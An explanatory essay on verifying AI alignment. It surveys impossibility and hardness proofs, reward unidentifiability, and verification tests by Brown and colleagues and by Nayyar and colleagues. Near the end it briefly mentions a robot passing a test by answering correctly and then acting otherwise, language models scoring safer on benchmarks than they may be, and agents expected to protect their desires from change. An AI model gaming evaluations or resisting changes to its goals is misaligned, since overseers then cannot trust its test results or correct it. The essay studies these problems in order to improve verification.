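Audits, reward distances, rollouts and searches can all reveal that a learned function has gone wrong, but a clean result may only mean that they missed the problem. Verification aims to establish that a function serves the intended goal in every situation of some stated kind. Several papers claim to prove that this is impossible for advanced AI. Some of the proofs fail, and the valid ones rule out less than the papers' titles suggest.

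### No single checker for every program

Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of what programs compute, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo et al., 2024) applies the theorem to AI. It assumes that a judge already exists, a function J(i, o) that returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. A universal verifier would read the code of any AI system and report whether J accepts all of its outputs. To show that no such verifier can exist, the paper describes a program that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the program's own code. If the verifier returns "aligned", the program produces an output that J rejects. If it returns "misaligned", the program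 produces only outputs that J accepts, so the verifier is wrong in both cases.

A tester can still check a particular program. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops, so if its input is L bits long, a tester can run it on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and apply J to each output. If the household robot's reward model reads 20 yes-or-no facts about a room, it has 1,048,576 possible inputs, which a laptop could easily check. With 300 facts, it has more possible inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the check is possible in principle but nobody could finish it.

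Even with 20 facts, J is a serious obstacle, because the owner can't judge a million rooms and nobody has written down her wishes as a function. Exhaustive checking therefore suits narrow rules that somebody can write down, such as "a plan that leaves the stove on must score below the same plan with the stove off".

Melo and colleagues also describe a less demanding use for such a rule. The system can apply J to each output as it runs and replace any rejected output with a harmless default, so it satisfies J by construction even if nobody has verified the network. The guarantee is weaker for an agent that calls the network in a loop, because the loop may never stop and J checks only individual outputs, not their combined effect. Limiting the number of steps ensures that the loop stops, but checking the combined effect requires a rule that evaluates whole runs.

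Some obstacles to verification remain even if we consider only finite environments. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, a classic result, to rule out a general procedure for checking claims about finite environments of every size. The robot's makers could avoid this problem by guaranteeing its behaviour only in houses up to some maximum size, though there might still be far too many such houses to check.

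### Hard in the worst case

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, proves that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete. One counterexample is enough to show that a system is not perfectly safe, but every known method that can always confirm perfect safety may need an amount of work that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

The proof takes any logical formula with m true-or-false variables and constructs a policy that acts safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for that input. The policy is always safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs, and confirming this is a standard hard problem.

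This proof shows only that some policies are hard to check. A reward model that adds up 300 yes-or-no facts, each with a fixed weight, has 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs, but its highest score can be found in a single pass through the weights by adding up the positive ones. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, lists similar hardness results for several kinds of neural network. He doubts that general guarantees are achievable, but notes that these are worst-case results and that restricted systems or properties may be easier to verify.

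Yao argues that verification remains hard when people tolerate a small error rate, even at the rate of about one in a billion that Yao expects society to demand. But the proof only covers error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of variables. With 100 variables, that limit is less than one in 10³⁰, and it halves with each added variable. For a rate of one in a billion, about three billion random audits that find no errors would give 95% confidence. That is a lot of audits, but the number doesn't double with each added variable.

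Yao also states a theorem that robustly safe networks have zero volume in the space of all possible weights, which would mean that training almost never finds one. Yao argues that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can always push a network's safety margin below the required threshold, but the proof also assumes that the margin changes continuously with the weights. Under that assumption, if a network's margin is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.1, all networks with sufficiently similar weights are also above 0.1, so safe networks have nonzero volume. In Yao's own sample of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) met a probabilistic safety threshold. Safe policies were rare by that standard, but random sampling could find them.

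### What changes when the system keeps updating

Gumbau Mezquita asks whether a guarantee can survive the next update. He treats the update rule as a procedure that turns one program into the next, and proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether an update will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, because whether the update preserves that status is itself a property of what the program computes.

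That step requires the next version's behaviour to depend only on the current version's behaviour, and not on its code or weights. Neural networks generally don't meet this condition. Suppose two reward models both calculate a score as a × b × the number of toys on the shelves. In one, a is 1 and b is 4, and in the other both are 2, so both models give 4 points per toy. The owner then enters 5 as the correct score for a single toy, and each model takes one gradient step on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1. The first model's score for one toy rises to 5.74 and the second's to 4.84. The two functions were identical before the update but not after, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply.

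Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a system already known to be safe will still be safe after the next update. His own example shows that this doesn't follow. In that example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the update deletes every answer except the one for input 0. The update therefore makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about all of them. The general question is undecidable in this example only because no algorithm can always tell whether the current program is safe.

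Suppose the robot's final component blocks every plan that opens the cupboard, and no update can alter that component. If the component recognises such plans correctly, the robot will never open the cupboard, however much its value function changes. This is an exception to the paper's main conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes an update rule that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

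Updating makes verification harder because a check covers only the version that the makers tested. They need either a proof about the update rule or a new check after every update. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a new check comes too late, because the updated system acts before anyone has verified it. This is a serious problem for an agent that learns while it works, but less so for a robot that the makers retrain overnight, because they can check the new copy before installing it.

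He also doubts that a second AI could do the checking, because a supervisor able to understand a general system would be just as general and would need its own supervisor. However, checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. A system that proposes an update could also supply a proof that the update is safe, and a simple fixed program could check the proof. The paper includes this technique, known as proof-carrying code, among containment methods that have drawbacks. Its drawback is that the checker also rejects safe updates that nobody can prove safe.

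### Behaviour doesn't determine the goal

A different obstacle would remain even with unlimited computing power. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that an agent's behaviour can't separate its goals from its planning errors unless the observer makes further assumptions. Suppose the robot always puts the toys in the cupboard. At least four explanations fit:

- It wants toys in the cupboard and plans well.
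- It wants toys on the shelves but wrongly expects the shelves to collapse.
- It wants to keep toys out of the cupboard but always picks the plan it likes least.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed habit.

More observations won't help if each explanation predicts the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some wrong explanations are about as simple as any that fit. Which explanation is right matters when something in the robot changes. For example, if its beliefs about the shelves improve, the second robot will start using the shelves, but the first won't.

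If we assume that the robot plans perfectly, we can rule out the second and third explanations, but we still can't identify a unique goal. Many rewards lead to the same best policy, and a reward of zero everywhere is compatible with any behaviour. But the makers only need to know whether everything the robot might do under its reward is acceptable, and they can know that without knowing the exact reward.

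### A driving test for robots

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, turn this idea into a formal task. They compare it to a driving test: the tester wants one short set of questions that any robot can take, and that only robots with acceptable goals will pass. If R is the owner's reward and π is the robot's policy, the robot passes in principle if

V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s) ≤ ε for every situation s

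The first term is the highest expected reward that any policy can achieve from s, and the second is the expected reward of the robot's policy. The difference is the robot's regret from s, so this definition limits the worst case instead of the average. If ε is zero, the robot must act optimally in every situation.

Merely watching the robot can never establish this, because no finite number of clean observations rules out an occasional random mistake. Brown and colleagues therefore assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it only takes actions that are best under some reward R′ of its own. They also assume that both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features:

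R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

The robot's reward has the same form but may have different weights, w′. The features can be complicated, even outputs of a neural network, but the tester has to know their values.

### Two questions that cover a whole house

Suppose the robot's reward has only two features, the number of toys it puts on the shelves and the minutes it spends fetching them. The owner's weights are 4 per toy and −1 per minute, so she wants the robot to fetch any toy that takes less than four minutes. The toys in her house take 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 or 8 minutes to fetch, and the robot decides separately whether to fetch each one.

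Let the robot's weights be w₁ and w₂. It will make the right decision about every toy if it strictly prefers fetching the 3-minute toy to leaving it, and leaving the 5-minute toy to fetching it:

w₁ + 3w₂ > 0 and w₁ + 5w₂ < 0

Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives 2w₂ < 0, so time must count against a plan. The two conditions together then mean that a toy must be worth between three and five minutes. A robot that fetches the 3-minute toy will also fetch any closer toy, and a robot that leaves the 5-minute toy will also leave any toy further away, so no other questions are needed.

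| Robot's weights (toy, minute) | Value of fetching the 3-minute toy | Value of fetching the 5-minute toy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, −1 | 1 | −1 | Passes |
| 8, −2 | 2 | −2 | Passes |
| 4.5, −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Passes |
| 2, −1 | −1 | −3 | Fails, because it leaves the 3-minute toy |
| 10, −1 | 7 | 5 | Fails, because it fetches toys that are too far away |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Fails, because it might do anything |

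The robot with weights of 4.5 and −1 has slightly different preferences from its owner's, but it makes the choice she would want for every toy in this house. If a toy turned up 4.2 minutes away, the robot would fetch it even though she would prefer that it didn't. The result therefore applies to this house, but not to every house.

Brown and colleagues follow the same steps in general. For every situation, they compare each best action under the owner's reward with each worse action. If Φ(s, a) is the discounted total of each feature that follows from taking action a in situation s and then acting as the owner would want, the robot's weights must satisfy

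w′ · [ Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b) ] > 0

for every best action a and every worse action b. Many of these conditions are redundant, like the ones about the 1-minute and 8-minute toys, and a standard optimisation method called linear programming removes them. Any rational robot that satisfies the rest is acceptable in that environment.

A tester can check the conditions in several ways. The simplest is to read the robot's weights. If the tester can only ask for the reward in chosen situations, k features require at most k answers, because the weights then follow from a set of linear equations. If the tester can query the robot's value functions instead, each reward follows from

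R′(s) = Q*(s, a) − γ · average of V*(s′)

where Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in s and then acting in the best way under R′, and V*(s′) is the value of the next situation. With 10 features and at most three possible next situations, this takes no more than 40 queries. However, the tester has to know how likely each next situation is, and the robot's values have to be exactly right for its own reward. The critics in language-model training were often far from accurate, so this method could recover the wrong reward from them.

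The test can't detect a feature that the tester doesn't know about. If the robot also has a weight of 20 on the owner's smile, it will still answer both questions correctly as long as neither plan makes her smile. It may then tell jokes to make her smile instead of fetching toys.

### Why checking can take fewer questions than learning

A tester can find an unknown number between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 by asking six yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the range. To check a claim that the number is within 0.01 of 0.62, the tester only has to ask whether it is at least 0.61 and whether it is at most 0.63. At a precision of one millionth, finding the number takes 19 questions, but checking it still takes two. The number of questions needed to find the answer grows with the logarithm of the precision, while a tester who already knows the right answer only has to check both sides of it.

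Brown and colleagues prove a similar result for whole reward functions. Amin and Singh's earlier method learns an agent's reward, but the number of queries it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of situations and of the precision. Brown and colleagues need two queries, regardless of the number of situations. Their proof assumes the tester can build any environment, but it doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum of known features.

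The tester rescales the owner's reward so that the best situation scores 1 and the worst scores 0. In each test environment, the robot can stay where it is forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to either the best or the worst situation. Suppose the owner's score for the current situation is 0.6 and the tolerance is 0.05. In the first environment, the gamble has a 55% chance of leading to the best situation, so the robot should stay. In the second, the chance is 65%, so it should gamble. If the robot does both, its own score for the situation, on the same scale, is between 0.55 and 0.65.

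Each environment offers a gamble like this in every situation except the best and the worst, so the robot's two policies cover all those situations. If every score is within ε(1 − γ)/2 of the owner's, the robot can lose at most ε in any environment with the same situations and reward. When γ is 0.9, a tolerance of 0.05 limits the loss to 1.

The two queries are very large. With 1,000 situations, each returns a policy with 998 choices. The tester also has to create gambles between the best and worst possible outcomes, which may be feasible in a simulator but not in somebody's home. And the proof doesn't account for a robot that is indifferent to everything, which could give all the right answers by chance.

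Verification takes fewer questions than learning because the tester can choose questions around a known answer. When the tester can only ask the robot to compare randomly generated stretches of behaviour, verification takes a logarithmic number of questions, as learning does.

### How well the tests worked

One of Brown and colleagues' test environments was a small grid with a reward of 50 for reaching the goal, -1 for each ordinary square and -50 for each water square. Two comparisons were enough to verify any rational robot there. The first tested whether the robot preferred reaching the goal to visiting more ordinary squares, and the second tested whether it preferred ordinary squares to water.

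They then generated random grids and robots with the wrong rewards. Reading the weights and asking for comparisons both identified every misaligned robot, as the theory predicts. They also tried three methods that rely only on which action a robot would take in selected squares, and all three sometimes passed a misaligned robot. One of these methods tested every square where the choice of action matters a lot. It needed many more questions as the grid grew, even though the reward was no more complicated.

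The most realistic experiment used a driving simulator with continuous movement. The tester didn't have a written reward, so an algorithm first asked a simulated person to compare pairs of journeys and then built a test from the answers. The best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 comparisons collected. A reward function counted as aligned if it agreed with the true one on a pool of comparisons, so the experiment didn't measure how well a car would drive.

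When the researchers compared trajectories themselves, the best accuracy was 72%, on a set of rewards chosen so that about half were aligned. They decided which rewards were truly aligned by looking at one trajectory for each. They call this procedure "unjustified" because a reward can produce a sensible trajectory and still be wrong in situations that the trajectory never reaches. The gap between 100% and 72% suggests that short tests depend heavily on knowing the right answers, although this was only a pilot study.

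### Checking only what changed

If the makers have verified one version of the robot, they might be able to verify the next by checking only the parts that changed. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) presents such a method for assessing an agent's abilities. In the paper's example, a planetary rover could collect rock samples with its battery half full. After an update it needs a full battery, but the mission planners don't know this.

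The method starts from a model of the old rover that lists the facts each action requires and the facts it changes. It then works in two stages:

1. Compare the old model with a few observations of the updated agent, and mark every entry that might have changed.
2. For each marked entry, ask the agent's simulator what would happen if it tried a certain action in a certain situation, and discard the possibilities that don't fit the answer.

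Lost abilities are harder to find than new ones, because watching an agent succeed doesn't reveal what it can no longer do. Nayyar and colleagues therefore have the agent find the shortest plan it can. If the old model allows a shorter plan for the same task, the agent must have lost some ability, and the search for it can start at the first step where the two plans differ.

Tests of the method covered six standard planning problems, with a single observed run of 10 actions for each. In the largest problem, half of the 402 entries had changed, and the method needed an average of 61 queries, compared with 316 for an earlier method that starts from nothing. In the smallest, with 20 entries, it needed 6.5 queries, compared with 15 for the earlier method. It needed fewer queries when less had changed.

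These savings reduce accuracy because the method only checks entries that conflict with its observations and can miss other changes. When every entry had changed, it was still at least 50% accurate in all six problems, but the earlier method finds the complete model if it runs all of its queries. The newer method also needs a correct old model, the same vocabulary before and after the update, full knowledge of each situation, actions with predictable results, and a simulator that returns correct answers.

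Nayyar and colleagues assess an agent's abilities rather than its goals, but the same approach could work for rewards with separate parts, such as the assessments in Byrnes's two-layer design. If an update can change only the assessment of whether the owner can find her things, the makers can keep their earlier checks of the other assessments and focus on testing whether she can find her toys.

An ordinary neural network doesn't offer this advantage, because a single gradient step usually changes most of its weights and can affect scores for unrelated inputs. Reward distances can help show where two versions disagree, but only on the inputs the tester tries. Byrnes's update rule adjusts the desirability of whatever the agent is thinking about, so a record of its thoughts might narrow the search, though the makers would still have to know what those thoughts meant.

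### Conditions that make verification tractable

Tests that rely on a robot's answers assume that its answers match how it would act. A robot that knew the right answers could pass the toy test by claiming to prefer the 3-minute toy and then ignore it at home. Großmann cites evidence that this concern also applies to language models. In one study, models trained on descriptions of safety evaluations refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, so their scores may have overstated how safe they were. It is harder for a policy to influence a test that reads the reward model's scores directly, although the policy can still affect the data used to train the next version of the reward model.

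The table lists the main conditions behind the positive results. The column on brain-like agents is based on Byrnes's description of such agents, so its entries are predictions rather than measurements.

| Condition | Which result needs it | Do language-model rewards meet it? | Do brain-like agents meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit target | Exhaustive checks and output filters (Melo and colleagues), and exact tests (Brown and colleagues) | Only for narrow goals, such as a correct answer to a sum | Only for narrow rules |
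| Known and stable features | Tests with a few chosen comparisons (Brown and colleagues) and checks of changes (Nayyar and colleagues) | Mostly not, because training creates the features and retraining can alter them | No, because concepts have no labels and shift as the agent learns |
| Bounded inputs | Exhaustive checks (Melo and colleagues) | Yes, if responses have a maximum length, but there are far too many to check | Perhaps in principle, but not at a practical size |
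| Known dynamics | Recovering a reward from value functions (Brown and colleagues) and predicting an agent's actions (Nayyar and colleagues) | Yes for scoring one complete response, but usually not for agents that use tools | No, because the agent has only a learned model of the world |
| Access to the function | Reward and value queries (Brown and colleagues) | Yes, for the developers | Partly, because developers can read the numbers but may not know what they refer to |
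| Rational planning | Extending a test result to new behaviour (Brown and colleagues) | Not for checking the scores, but the trained policy may not maximise them | Only roughly |
| Limited updates | Keeping earlier checks valid, as in the method of Nayyar and colleagues | Yes, while developers keep the reward model fixed | No, if desires keep changing during use |
| A test the system cannot influence | Any test that relies on the system's own answers, including those of Brown and colleagues | Mostly, if testers read the scores directly and use data that the policy didn't produce | Doubtful, because Byrnes expects capable agents to protect their desires |
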